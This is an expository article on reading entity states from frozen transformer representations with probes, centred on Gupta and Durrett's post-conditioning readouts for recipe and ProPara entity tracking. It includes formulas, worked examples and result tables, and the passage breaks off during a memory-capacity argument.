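# Reading entity states from frozen transformer representations: post-conditioning probes and what they show about encoded knowledge

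## What it means to read an entity's state from a frozen model

An entity readout is a way to find out what information a language model's internal vectors contain about one person or thing in a text. A researcher runs the text through a transformer language model, saves the vectors it computes, and trains a small classifier to answer a question from them, such as which box holds the key or whether the butter is already in the bowl. The language model is "frozen", meaning that its own weights stay fixed while the classifier trains.

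Language models track entities well when judged only by their answers. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave people and a range of models short stories about objects carried from place to place, then asked where one object had ended up. When people had to write the answer themselves, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the most complex ones they saw. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters, stayed close to perfect accuracy at every level of complexity. But the question names the object, so one has to examine the model's vectors to learn whether they already contained the object's location or the model worked it out only after the question.

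### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers; Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual depth at 12 to 96 layers or more. Within a layer, the step that matters most for entities is attention, because it alone carries information from one token to another. In the textbook's simplified version, the attention output for token i is a weighted sum of vectors,

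a(i) = Σ α(i, j) · x(j),

where x(j) is the vector of token j and the weights α(i, j) add up to one. Token j gets a large weight when its vector closely matches that of token i. A full transformer computes the match with learned matrices and runs several such sums side by side, so that different sums can pick up different relations between words. A feedforward network then reworks each token's vector separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the whole update in one line, leaving out normalisation and the encoding of word order:

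h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l).

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l, a is what attention adds, and f is what the feedforward network adds. A 100-token text in a 30-layer model yields 3,000 hidden states, and anyone building a readout has to choose among them. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) takes one vector per sentence from layer 14 of a seven-billion-parameter model. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reads the hidden states of the last token before the model's answer and trains separate probes at every layer.

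The tokens that a given token can attend to depend on the family of model. In a left-to-right model, such as GPT and nearly every chatbot since, the sum above runs only over j ≤ i, so a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the text before it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired, or too wide. At the word "it", a left-to-right model can't yet determine whether the word refers to the chicken or the road. In a bidirectional encoder, every hidden state can reflect the whole text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the best-known one, BERT, in a later draft of the textbook. It is trained to guess a masked word from the words on both sides.

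In a left-to-right model, the hidden state at a word can't contain information from later words, which limits where a probe can find an entity's state. If a story opens by saying where the key is and moves it later, the hidden state at that first mention of "key" is the same whatever the later sentences say. A probe for the final location has to read a later token, so Liu uses the punctuation mark that closes each sentence. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tried to recover the final contents of a beaker from the words that first describe it, before any pouring or draining. This could not work in a left-to-right model, but their models, BART and T5, have bidirectional encoders, so the hidden states at those early words can contain information from the later instructions.

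### Entity states in a short story

An entity state is what is true of a person or thing at a given point in a text. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) tests whether models can track such states, using seven boxes, 100 possible objects and up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them.

| | Sentence | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
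| 1 | The key is in Box 1, the apple is in Box 2, and Box 3 is empty. | key | apple | empty |
| 2 | Move the key from Box 1 to Box 3. | empty | apple | key |
| 3 | Put the bell into Box 1. | bell | apple | key |
| 4 | Remove the apple from Box 2. | bell | empty | key |
| 5 | Move the contents of Box 3 to Box 2. | bell | key | empty |

Each row gives the correct state after its sentence. A whole row is the global state, while the contents of one box or the location of one object is a local state. Much of the table is not stated in the text. Sentence 2 leaves Box 1 empty without stating it explicitly, and sentence 5 moves the key without naming it. Kim and Schuster deliberately added instructions like sentence 5 because following them requires information from earlier sentences. Sentences 3 and 4 don't move the key, so a correct state must also keep its location unchanged.

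Some cases need a convention, such as the bell before sentence 3, when the text has not yet mentioned it. Li and colleagues describe a state as a list of propositions, such as contains(chest, key), each true, false or unknown given the text so far. In that scheme, the bell's location is unknown. Tang and colleagues give every object one of eight labels, seven for the boxes and one for "not present". The "not present" label would cover both the bell before sentence 3 and the apple after sentence 4.

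States of this kind hold only within one text. A model can't learn where this key is from its training data, and another story could put it elsewhere. By contrast, a model learns a real person's birthplace in training. The birthplace stays the same across texts, and the name alone may be enough to retrieve it. Li and colleagues exclude such background knowledge and study only new situations. Kim and Schuster point out that eggs often end up in a bowl, so a model can use background knowledge to guess correctly about a recipe without following it. They chose boxes and objects that give no such hints. Drożdż and Heilbron reran their stories with made-up words and with improbable objects, and the models remained accurate.

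### What a probe is

The commonest readout is a probe, a classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. Take a hidden state h with d numbers and a label y with K possible values. For the key in the story K is 4: three boxes, or none of them. The simplest probe computes

p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b).

W is a K × d matrix of weights and b is a list of K offsets, so Wh + b gives one score per label. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Training adjusts only W and b, to make the correct labels as probable as possible on one set of texts, and the test uses other texts. If the probe picks the right box in the test stories more often than chance, the vectors must contain information that correlates with the key's location.

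Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing in general terms, with a model f, a classifier g that maps f's representation of a text at some layer to a property z, and a dataset for each. Belinkov spells out these parts because the score depends on the classifier and the examples the researcher picked, as well as on the model.

The formula above is a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it can pick out only information that h already encodes in a simple form. A bilinear probe also takes a vector e for the entity or proposition and scores the pair as eᵀWh. One set of weights then serves many entities, which suited the many objects and relations in Li and colleagues' data from text-based games. For any single e, the score is still linear in h. A multilayer probe adds a layer between vector and label, softmax(W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂), where σ is a simple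 nonlinear function, so it can combine pieces of information. Suppose h records the key's box and the apple's box separately, and the probe must predict whether the two share a box. No weighted sum of the separate records gives the answer in general. A multilayer probe can make the comparison itself, so its success would be weaker evidence that the model had made it.

Researchers disagree over which kind to prefer. Belinkov reports the case for linear probes, that a more complex one may infer features which the network never uses, and also the opposite view of Pimentel and colleagues, who want the most complex probe because it gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain. These are answers to somewhat different questions. The choice can swing a result enormously, though. From the same frozen vectors, Liu located objects with 42.0% accuracy using a linear probe and 98.1%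 using a decoder that combines evidence from all the sentences and has a built-in rule that a carried object goes where its carrier goes. (The second decoder also trained on other labels: where the people were and who held what.)

### Scores and what to compare them with

A probe's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right, means little without a comparison. Guessing at random among K labels gives an accuracy of 1/K, or about 0.12 for Tang and colleagues' eight labels and 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. But real labels are rarely evenly distributed, so a probe can beat random guessing by always giving the most common answer. If each box holds at most three of the 100 objects, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right at least 97% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore also report a "non-trivial" accuracy, which counts only the objects the text mentions.

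When yes and no answers are unevenly distributed, many studies report F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and R is recall, the share of true cases that it finds. Gupta and Durrett (2019), in *Effective Use of Transformer Networks for Entity Tracking*, show how much these measures can differ. Their task is to say, at each step of a recipe, whether a given ingredient is present. Always giving the more common answer is correct 57.27% of the time. A rule that answers yes only when the step names the ingredient has 64.39% accuracy and 84.94% precision. But its recall is just 20.25%, because it misses nearly every ingredient that has gone into a mixture, so its F1 is 32.70.

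Li and colleagues' probe got the state right for about 75% of beakers, but always predicting "no change" would score 62.7%, because that share had the same contents at the end as at the start. Kim and Schuster classed those cases as trivial. They did the same for beakers that ended up empty, where a single instruction to drain the beaker can reveal the answer. Trivial cases made up 87.6% of the data, and the probe was right on 86.8% of them. On the remaining 12.4%, it was right 3.1% of the time. Kim and Schuster leave open whether the set-up or the models caused this failure, but the beaker result is hardly evidence that the vectors followed changes.

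### Recovered, computed or used

A probe might pass such comparisons and correctly identify the box that holds the key. Researchers have taken results like this to support three increasingly strong claims: that the state can be recovered from the hidden states, that the model computed it, and that the model uses it.

The score measures only whether the state can be recovered from the vectors. The five sentences of the box story determine the state completely, so a capable enough decoder could work it out from any vectors that allow the sentences to be reconstructed. The state could therefore be recoverable even if the vectors hold only a record of the words.

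Saying that the model computed the state means that the model, not the probe, derived it from the words. Li and colleagues argue that their probe can read out a state but is too weak to derive one from the wording. As a check, they replaced the trained transformer with a randomly initialised one. On the text games, the share of entities with every proposition right dropped from over 95% to 74.5%. On beakers it dropped from about 75% to 64.9%, which is close to the "no change" score, probably because even a random network passes along the words of the initial description. Training therefore made a difference in both cases, but a smaller one on beakers than the raw 75% might suggest. Control tasks, which train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, are another way to check what the probe contributes.

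To say that the model uses the key's encoded location is to say that its next words would differ if the hidden state placed the key in another box. A probe score cannot establish this, because the probe plays no part in producing the model's output. Belinkov cites cases where a high probe score did not mean that the model used the property. Ravichander and colleagues found that a probe can learn to predict a property that didn't help the model with its task. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from hidden states, and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily make the model much worse at predicting words. Evidence of use has to come from interventions, in which researchers change a hidden state and check whether the output changes as predicted.

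Low scores are also hard to interpret. Liu's 42.0% shows only that a linear probe reads an object's location poorly from the single vector at the end of a sentence. The other decoder scored much better on vectors of the same kind. Some early studies went further and concluded from low scores that the property was missing from the vectors.

### Degrees of freezing

A "frozen" model may have been trained further before its weights were fixed. Liu and Tang and colleagues use published models as they are. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned BART and T5, training them further on texts from the test domain with ordinary text prediction and no state labels, and then froze the encoder. Without fine-tuning, the beaker score fell from 75.5% to 74.1% for T5 and from 75.0% to 69.3% for BART. The share of T5's texts with all seven beakers right fell more, from 14.3% to 4.3%.

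Gupta and Durrett train their transformer together with the classifier on labelled recipes, so the model is not strictly frozen and the labels shape its hidden states. Their work is still relevant because they coined the term "post-conditioning" for encoding a text without specifying the target entity and then giving the entity only to the classifier. With joint training, a success doesn't show what the model had encoded beforehand, since it may have learned the information from the labels. A failure is more informative than it would be with a frozen model, because training could adapt the vectors to the task, though only to a limited extent with 600 training recipes.

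## Naming the entity after the text is encoded

Suppose a recipe has ten ingredients and a researcher wants to know which of them a given step uses. The way to get this from a transformer with the least computation is to encode the recipe up to that step once, keep the hidden states, and run a small classifier on them for each ingredient. This is post-conditioning, which Gupta and Durrett call the most natural way to use a pretrained transformer for entity tracking. On recipes, both of their post-conditioned readouts did worse than a one-line rule with no learning, though part of that failure comes from the readouts themselves.

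### The RECIPES task

The recipes come from *Simulating Action Dynamics with Neural Process Networks* (2017), by Bosselut, Levy and colleagues. They labelled 65,816 recipes automatically, largely by matching words in the instructions against the ingredient list, and had crowdworkers annotate another 875 by hand. For each step, the crowdworkers noted which ingredients changed in location, temperature, shape, cleanliness, cookedness or composition, and which new combinations the step created. Gupta and Durrett use only the hand-annotated recipes, with 600 for training, 100 for development and 175 for testing. They also simplify the task to predicting whether a step involves a given ingredient.

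The question is easy when the step names the ingredient and hard when it doesn't. In one recipe in the dataset, the cook stirs together oats, sugar, flour and four other ingredients, and four steps later the whole instruction is "Let cool." The correct answer at that step is yes for all seven. An answer can also change back to no when the cook leaves a mixture alone and works on something else.

A "yes" label doesn't record what the ingredient has turned into, so flour in a bag and flour in a baked cookie get the same label. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* (2025) records which ingredients each step transforms into which others, for 100 recipes. The dataset's designers also noticed that when a step refers back to an earlier one, it is usually the step just before, and they sampled recipes to even out those distances. RECIPES has no such correction, so a readout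 may get many answers right using only the previous step.

Besides the majority and name-matching rules, Gupta and Durrett compare their readouts with a rule called First Occurrence, which proved hard to beat. It outputs no until a step names the ingredient, and yes from that step on. This would be correct if a recipe kept adding things to one mixture. The rule reaches an F1 of 74.6. Its recall is high, at 87.17%, but its precision is only 65.23% because it still outputs yes when later steps no longer involve the ingredient.

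The baseline for that F1 is about 60, which a rule that always answered yes would score because about 43% of the correct answers are yes.

Gupta and Durrett also split recall in two, following Bosselut and colleagues. One figure covers ingredients that the step mentions separately, the other covers ingredients that have already gone into a mixture. The name-matching rule finds 73.42% of the separately mentioned ingredients and 4.02% of the mixed ones, for a total of 20.25%. Those three numbers imply that mixed ingredients make up roughly 77% of all the yes cases. (The rule misses some separately mentioned ingredients because a recipe can list pecans and then call them nuts.)

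### GPT-indep: a linear layer on the text and the entity

Both readouts use GPT, OpenAI's left-to-right model from 2018. They represent the ingredient by a vector g(e), the sum of the learned input vectors of the tokens in its name, so "butter" has the same g(e) in every recipe.

For the readout called GPT-indep, Gupta and Durrett add a marker token at the end of the text. The marker can attend to everything before it, so its hidden state h(T) can serve as a summary of the text T. They join h(T) and g(e) end to end and apply one linear layer:

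p(y | T, e) = softmax(W[h(T); g(e)]).

This design has a limit that no amount of training can remove. A weighted sum over two joined vectors is a weighted sum over one plus a weighted sum over the other. If a(T) is the part of the yes score, minus the no score, that comes from the text, and b(e) is the part that comes from the ingredient, then:

1. The readout answers yes when a(T) + b(e) > 0.
2. In any text T, butter's total minus flour's total is (a(T) + b(butter)) − (a(T) + b(flour)) = b(butter) − b(flour), which does not depend on T.
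3. "Butter yes, flour no" requires that difference to be positive, and "flour yes, butter no" requires it to be negative, so the readout can't give the first answer for one recipe and the second for another.

This is an analysis of the formula, not a result that Gupta and Durrett report, although they remark that the layer learns its text and entity terms "without strong interaction". In effect, GPT-indep has one fixed ranking of all ingredients, and the text only moves the cut-off up or down that ranking. The same holds for two steps of a single recipe. If one step melts the butter and the next sifts the flour into a separate bowl, GPT-indep must get at least one of the four answers wrong.

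Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, describe the same limit for classifiers that take an image and a text. They built an artificial task in which the label depends on whether two vectors point in broadly the same direction, which can't be determined from either vector alone. A linear model on the joined vectors was 52.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and a small neural network was 99.0% accurate. But on seven real image-and-text tasks, removing the interactions from a model's predictions often reduced performance little or not at all. An additive readout can therefore perform reasonably well on real data. In a recipe, for example, a(T) might capture that the step handles a whole mixture, and b(e) that salt appears in more steps than parsley.

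Adding a hidden layer between the joined vectors and the answer is a simple way around the limit, because it lets the vectors interact. Training a separate probe for each entity, as Tang and colleagues do, is another, because it gives each object its own weights on the text. But each probe needs many training texts about its own object. That is feasible with 100 objects and generated stories about boxes, and much less so here, since Bosselut and colleagues' recipes involve a vocabulary of 2,996 ingredients.

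### GPT-attn: attention from the entity to the tokens

The other readout, GPT-attn, keeps the hidden states of all the tokens and uses the ingredient's vector to choose among them. It has four steps:

r(i) = g(e)ᵀ W h(i)

α(i) = exp(r(i)) / Σ exp(r(j))

c = Σ α(i) h(i)

p(y | T, e) = softmax(Vc)

r(i) measures how well token i matches the ingredient, using a learned matrix W. This is the bilinear form from the previous section, but its output is used as a weight rather than as the final answer. The weights α(i) add up to one, c is the weighted average of the hidden states, and a last linear layer V turns c into a yes or a no.

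Suppose the step is "Melt the butter and leave the flour in its bag" and each token's hidden state has only three numbers. The first two show whether the token refers to butter or flour, and the third is positive if the ingredient is in use and negative if it isn't. (Real hidden states have hundreds of numbers or more, and these rarely have such clear meanings.) Let g(butter) be (1, 0) and g(flour) be (0, 1), and let W compare these vectors with the first two numbers of each hidden state.

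| Token | Hidden state | Match with butter | Weight for butter | Match with flour | Weight for flour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| butter | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.11 |
| and | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| flour | (0, 2, −1) | 0 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.79 |

For butter, the third number of the average c is 0.79 × 1 + 0.11 × (−1) = 0.68. If V multiplies that number by 2 for the yes score and by −2 for the no score, the scores differ by 2.72, and softmax gives yes a probability of 0.94. For flour, the third number is −0.68 and the probability is 0.06. If the step is changed to "Leave the butter in its wrapper and sift the flour", the third numbers swap signs and the same W and V give 0.06 for butter and 0.94 for flour, a swap that GPT-indep can't produce with any weights.

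The same bilinear attention had worked well in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, where Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) used it to answer questions about news articles. They encoded the question and article separately with recurrent networks, so the article's vectors contained nothing about the question, and their system still found the missing name in 72.7% of test questions on CNN articles. However, they had 380,298 training examples and trained the encoders along with the attention. They also concluded that most of the questions could be answered from a single sentence, which suits attention because it only has to find the right place in the article.

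A recipe often has no right place to read an ingredient's state. The word "butter" in step 1 keeps the same hidden state however the recipe continues, so its match r(i) with the ingredient never changes either. If step 9 reads "pour the mixture into a tin", GPT-attn can answer correctly about butter in two ways, only the first of which would count as reading butter's state. The hidden state of "mixture" could contain the list of what went into it, in a form that W can match with the vector for butter. Or the readout could rely on general signs that most ingredients are in play, such as the word "mixture" itself.

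Attention readouts are still in use. *ReLope* (2026) uses one to pool the frozen hidden states of a model that takes text and images, and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. It learns a single query vector for all inputs, which adds only as many pooling weights as a hidden state has dimensions. GPT-attn instead builds a different query from each ingredient, so it has to learn a whole matrix, W. Because GPT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, W has about 590,000 entries, and 600 recipes is not much data for learning them, even though each recipe supplies many questions.

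### The scores

All figures are percentages except F1, which is on the same 0–100 scale. ELMo is an older recurrent language model that Gupta and Durrett also tested with post-conditioning, in two versions. The last row gives results for a GPT they trained without indicating in the input which ingredient the question was about.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Recall, mentioned separately | Recall, already mixed |
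|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Occurrence | 65.23 | 87.17 | 74.60 | 74.65 | 84.88 | 87.79 |
| GPT-indep | 67.05 | 69.07 | 68.04 | 72.28 | 47.09 | 75.79 |
| GPT-attn | 63.94 | 71.72 | 67.60 | 70.63 | 54.30 | 77.04 |
| ELMo, token version | 64.96 | 76.64 | 70.32 | 72.35 | 69.14 | 78.94 |
| ELMo, sentence version | 69.09 | 72.88 | 70.90 | 74.48 | 57.05 | 77.71 |
| GPT, no ingredient given | 67.47 | 60.46 | 63.77 | 70.64 | 35.82 | 67.97 |

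Recall of about 76% on mixed ingredients is weak evidence that GPT tracked them after mixing. Gupta and Durrett point out that First Occurrence does better, at 87.79%, and suggest that the readouts may have learned a poor imitation of it. The model in the last row isn't given the ingredient, so it has to give the same answer for all of them at any given step, and it still finds 67.97% of the mixed ones.

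The stranger failure is on ingredients that the step mentions separately. GPT-indep finds under half of them and GPT-attn finds 54.30%, while simple name-matching finds 73.42%. Bosselut and colleagues' network showed the opposite pattern on its test set, finding 74.88% of the unmixed ingredients and 20.45% of the mixed ones. This is roughly what one would expect, because it was trained on labels that came from name-matching.

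The additive limit partly explains GPT-indep's poor recall. When a step mentions some ingredients and not others, the correct answers differ within one text, and a fixed ranking of ingredients can't change to match them. In the terms of the derivation, the GPT with no ingredient has only a(T), and its accuracy is 70.64%. GPT-indep adds b(e) and gains 1.6 points. The comparison is rough because the two models also take in the recipe differently, but the gain is about as small as we would expect from the formula.

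GPT-attn is free of the limit and still fails, so the limit can't fully explain the failure. Its recall is 7 points higher than GPT-indep's on separately mentioned ingredients, where an interaction between text and entity ought to help. But its lower precision cancels that advantage, and its accuracy is level with that of the model given no ingredient. Hessel and Lee's later diagnostic would measure how much GPT-attn gained from the interaction. It would run the trained readout on every pairing of recipe and ingredient, including mismatched ones, then replace each score with the average for that recipe plus the average for that ingredient, minus the overall average. On the artificial task, this cut the neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%. If GPT-attn's accuracy barely changed, its attention would have been doing little more than GPT-indep does.

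Gupta and Durrett conclude that a transformer that encodes the text without the target entity fails to capture the details of each entity at each step. They report similar trends on ProPara, a dataset about scientific processes. The ELMo results complicate that conclusion a little. The token version, which also lacks the entity in its input, finds 69.14% of the separately mentioned ingredients, so naming the entity late does not by itself make the task impossible. The best evidence for their conclusion is that the same GPT reached an F1 of 82.0 when the ingredient's name was placed at the start of its input. The 600 recipes were evidently enough to learn the task in that form. But the pretrained attention layers could then match the name with the text, while GPT-attn had to learn its matching matrix from scratch, and I suspect this difference explains a good part of the gap.

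### Was the transformer frozen?

Gupta and Durrett don't state explicitly that they updated GPT's weights while training these two readouts, but the paper leaves little doubt that they did. Its introduction describes what they expected of a transformer's output "after fine-tuning on a target task". A note to the post-conditioning results refers to the standard GPT training procedure, which adjusts the whole network. GPT's original vocabulary also has no end marker like the one GPT-indep reads, so they had to train the marker's vector from scratch during fine-tuning. If GPT had been frozen, nothing would have trained it to gather a summary of the recipe at that marker.

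Changing the transformer's weights does not remove GPT-indep's additive limit, because the transformer still computes h(T) without the ingredient and the readout is still a sum. GPT-indep's low score therefore can't show that the hidden states failed to distinguish butter's state from flour's, since the readout could not have made full use of that distinction.

GPT-attn's low score is evidence that the arrangement is hard to learn from 600 recipes, even with fine-tuning. The score doesn't measure what GPT's vectors contained before this training, and they might have included states in a form that this readout misses.

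Neither readout had access to its earlier answers, and Liu's work on a frozen model shows how much that can matter. The decoder that reached 98.1% carried its answers forward from sentence to sentence and used each sentence's vector to decide when to change them. A version that had the same built-in rule about carried objects, but classified people's locations and objects' holders afresh at each sentence, reached only 46.2%. First Occurrence also carries its answer forward, from the first mention to the end of the recipe, which partly explains why it outperforms GPT-indep and GPT-attn.

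## Naming the entity before or inside the encoding

Gupta and Durrett improved on the weak post-conditioned scores by putting the ingredient's name in the transformer's input and running the transformer again for each ingredient. On the same recipes, F1 rose from about 68 to about 82. They attribute the gain to giving the name early, which lets GPT encode every word of the recipe in relation to that ingredient. But one of their versions gives the name only after the whole text and scores almost as well, so most of the gain probably comes from something else.

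### Four input templates

The entity's name can go before or after the text, and each input can be used for a single step (sentence level) or for every step (document level). In the table, t is the step in question and T is the last step. The answer marker is a special token whose hidden state goes to the classifier. The table omits the start marker and the separators.

| Template | Order of the input | Text that can attend to the name |
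|---|---|---|
| Sentence level, entity first | name, steps 1 to t − 1, step t, answer marker | all of it |
| Sentence level, entity last | steps 1 to t − 1, step t, name, answer marker | none of it |
| Document level, entity first | name, step 1, answer marker, step 2, answer marker, and so on to step T | all of it |
| Document level, entity last | step 1, name, answer marker, step 2, name, answer marker, and so on to step T | everything after step 1 |

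The last column holds for a left-to-right model such as GPT. Take the recipe "Melt the butter. Sift in the flour. Pour the mixture into a tin", with a question about butter at step 3. When the name comes first, the word "mixture" can attend to the name, so its hidden state can record that the mixture contains butter. In the sentence-level template with the name last, "mixture" has the same hidden state whether the question is about butter, flour or salt. GPT therefore encodes the text as it does in post-conditioning, and only the hidden states at the name and the answer marker can combine information about the text and the target.

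Even in the document-level template with the name last, the name first appears after step 1 and every later step can attend to it, so GPT encodes only step 1 without it. Both document-level templates also have an answer marker after each step. Each marker can attend to the earlier ones, so the model can build on what it computed for earlier steps, which neither post-conditioned readout could do.

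### Results on the recipes

Gupta and Durrett fine-tuned GPT on each template, and also fine-tuned BERT, whose tokens can all attend to the name wherever it stands.

| Model and template | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Recall, mentioned separately | Recall, already mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72.49 | 80.09 | 76.10 | 78.50 | 84.30 | 78.82 |
| GPT, sentence level, entity last | 75.27 | 83.85 | 79.33 | 81.32 | 87.28 | 82.81 |
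| GPT, sentence level, entity first | 76.70 | 83.98 | 80.17 | 82.26 | 88.20 | 82.69 |
| GPT, document level, entity last | 79.19 | 83.82 | 81.44 | 83.67 | 88.11 | 82.51 |
| GPT, document level, entity first | 79.85 | 84.19 | 81.96 | 84.16 | 87.91 | 83.05 |

Training GPT on unlabelled recipes before the labelled ones raises the best F1 to 82.50. Every row scores above the First Occurrence rule's 74.6, although the rule still finds more of the mixed ingredients. The biggest improvement is on ingredients that the step mentions separately, where the templates find 87% to 88% and GPT's two post-conditioned readouts find about half.

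### How much of the gain comes from the early name?

The sentence-level, entity-last template is the most informative row. GPT encodes the text without the target, as in post-conditioning, but the name is inside the input, as in the entity-first template. F1 rises by 11.3 points from GPT-indep to entity-last. Moving the name to the front adds only 0.8, and recall is no better on mixed ingredients (82.69% against 82.81%), where following the target through the text ought to help most. Gupta and Durrett give a single score for each template, on 175 test recipes, so the 0.8-point difference could easily be chance.

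GPT-indep and the entity-last template differ in their readout. GPT-indep combines the name with the text in one weighted sum after the last layer. In the entity-last template, the name and the answer marker go through all twelve of GPT's layers and can attend to the text's hidden states at each layer, so GPT's own pretrained layers serve as a deep readout.

Two further results fit this explanation. Gupta and Durrett trained a smaller transformer from scratch, apparently with the best of the four templates, and it reached an F1 of only 69.83. Naming the entity early therefore helps little without pretrained weights, though the smaller size may account for part of the shortfall. They also gave the sentence-level, entity-first GPT only the name and the current step. Its F1 was 71.67, higher than that of either post-conditioned GPT readout, although those had the whole recipe up to that step.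 The post-conditioned readouts are evidently failing to connect the name with the words in the current step.

Fine-tuning can't explain the jump from GPT-indep to the entity-last template, since training adjusted GPT's weights in both, but it could shrink the difference between entity-last and entity-first. Over 600 training recipes, a model that always receives the name last can learn to encode each ingredient's state before it sees which one is named. A frozen model hasn't had this training, so naming the entity first might make more than a 0.8-point difference for it. Running both templates through an unmodified GPT and training only a probe on the answer marker would test this.

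### What the models rely on

Even the best scores are weak evidence of tracking. The GPT with no ingredient name was right about 71% of the time. More tellingly, the model that had only the current step found 72.52% of the mixed ingredients, compared with 82.69% for the model with the full context. Most of these cases can therefore be answered correctly without any information about what went into the mixture.

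Gupta and Durrett also deleted words from the test recipes. Accuracy fell from 84.59% to 82.71% without the names of the other ingredients, to 79.08% without the verbs, and to 77.79% without both. Part of each drop may come from the text reading unnaturally after the deletions, but verbs clearly matter more than the other ingredients. In one example, the word that most influenced the answer about butter, apart from "butter" itself, was "dredge". Butter has often been used by the time a recipe mentions dredging, so the word is a reasonable clue, and a model can use it without having tracked the butter.

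The hardest test uses the 1,049 pairs of consecutive steps in the test set where the correct answer changes from no to yes and the ingredient is by then part of a mixture. Gupta and Durrett report 51.1% accuracy, though by their own counts the model got both steps right in 526 pairs, or 50.1%. Two independent answers at the model's overall accuracy of 84.16% would both be right about 71% of the time. In 301 pairs the model answered yes at both steps, as First Occurrence would. Its second answer was right in 827 pairs, or 79%. So the model usually detects that a mixture is in use, but it makes more errors at the step before, when the cook has set the mixture aside.

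Including the entity's name in the input helps the model find more than exact matches. In 552 cases, a step mentions an ingredient under another name, such as "nuts" for pecans. The model found 67.9% of these, while exact matching would find none, though its recall for separately mentioned ingredients in general was much higher, at 87.91%.

### ProPara

Recipes reuse the same few actions, so a second kind of text helps. *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text* (2018) introduced ProPara, a dataset of 488 short paragraphs about processes such as hydroelectricity generation. It has 81,000 annotations, according to *CLMSM* (2023). They record whether each entity exists after each sentence, and where it is. The standard questions are whether the process creates, destroys or moves an entity, at which step, and where.

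For this task, Gupta and Durrett used the document-level, entity-first template and added a final layer that chooses the best overall sequence of states and rules out impossible ones, such as a move after destruction. GPT scored 73.52% on whether a change happens and 52.21% on the step at which it happens, and BERT scored almost the same. Their earlier system, which uses ELMo to encode each paragraph once for all entities, scored 73.68% and 47.09%. The new system was about 5 points better at locating changes but no better at detecting them. The pretrained model changed along with the input, so naming the entity first may not explain the gain.

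Results from later systems are also mixed. *Coalescing Global and Local Information for Procedural Text Understanding* (Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022) sorts ProPara systems by whether they encode the text separately for each entity. KOALA, from *Knowledge-Aware Procedural Text Understanding with Multi-Stage Training* (2020), encodes the paragraph once for all entities and has an F1 of 70.4 for a whole document's inputs, outputs, conversions and moves. It beats two systems that encode the text separately for each entity, DynaPro (65.5) and TSLM (68.6). Ma and colleagues' own system, which encodes the text separately for every entity at every step, reaches 72.4. A shared encoding can evidently support good tracking, at least when it has a better readout than GPT-indep and, in KOALA's case, extra training on Wikipedia and a database of common-sense facts.

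When Ma and colleagues removed the entity's name from their input, mean F1 fell from 71.3 to 55.1. Their readout has no other place for the name, so without it the model must give the same answers for every entity in a paragraph. It mostly predicts that nothing happens, with a precision of 84.9% and a recall of 40.8%. The 16-point drop therefore reflects the loss of the name altogether, and measuring the value of naming the entity early would require a comparison with a model that receives the name later.

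The form of the question can matter as much as its presence. In *Entity Tracking via Effective Use of Multi-Task Learning Model and Mention-guided Decoding*, Singh, Bai and Wang (2022) fine-tuned T5 on inputs that begin with a question such as "What is the state of water in step 2?", followed by the possible answers and the numbered steps. This format scored 73.1 on the ProPara test set and 74.1 on the development set, where two other formats scored 68.1 and 45.1. All three formats name the entity. The other two differ from the first in several ways, such as leaving out the possible answers or asking about all steps together, but the largest gap, 29 points, is far bigger than any effect of the name's position in the recipes.

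Research on ProPara has largely kept this design. *Order-Based Pre-training Strategies for Procedural Text Understanding* (2024) still treats the dataset as question answering about one given entity at a time.

### The cost of one run per entity

Encoding a text separately for each entity multiplies the computation. For a 100-token recipe with ten ingredients and eight steps of equal length, post-conditioning can encode the 100 tokens once and reuse the representations. The document-level, entity-first template needs ten runs, or about 1,000 tokens of recipe. The sentence-level, entity-first template needs a separate run for each of the 80 combinations of ingredient and step. Each run covers a bit more than half the recipe on average, for a total of about 4,500 tokens.

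A left-to-right model avoids most of this computation if the name comes last. The text's hidden states are then the same for all ten ingredients, so a program can store them and compute new states only for the name and the answer marker. *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (2026) applies the idea to general question answering. It puts the shared text and all the questions into one input, with a mask that stops the questions from attending to one another. The text's hidden states can't be reused if the name comes first, because each name changes the states of everything after it.

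### The memory argument

There is a theoretical reason to expect that naming the entity early helps. It concerns a program that reads the story once, keeps only a running summary, and receives the question at the end. If the story has seven objects in seven boxes, and any box can hold any number of them, there are 7⁷ = 823,543 possible arrangements.

1. If two different arrangements led to the same summary, at least one object would be in different boxes in the two.
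2. Asked about that object, the program would give the same answer for both, and one of the answers would be wrong.
3. It therefore needs a separate summary for each arrangement, which takes log₂(7⁷) = 7 × log₂ 7, or about 19.7 bits.

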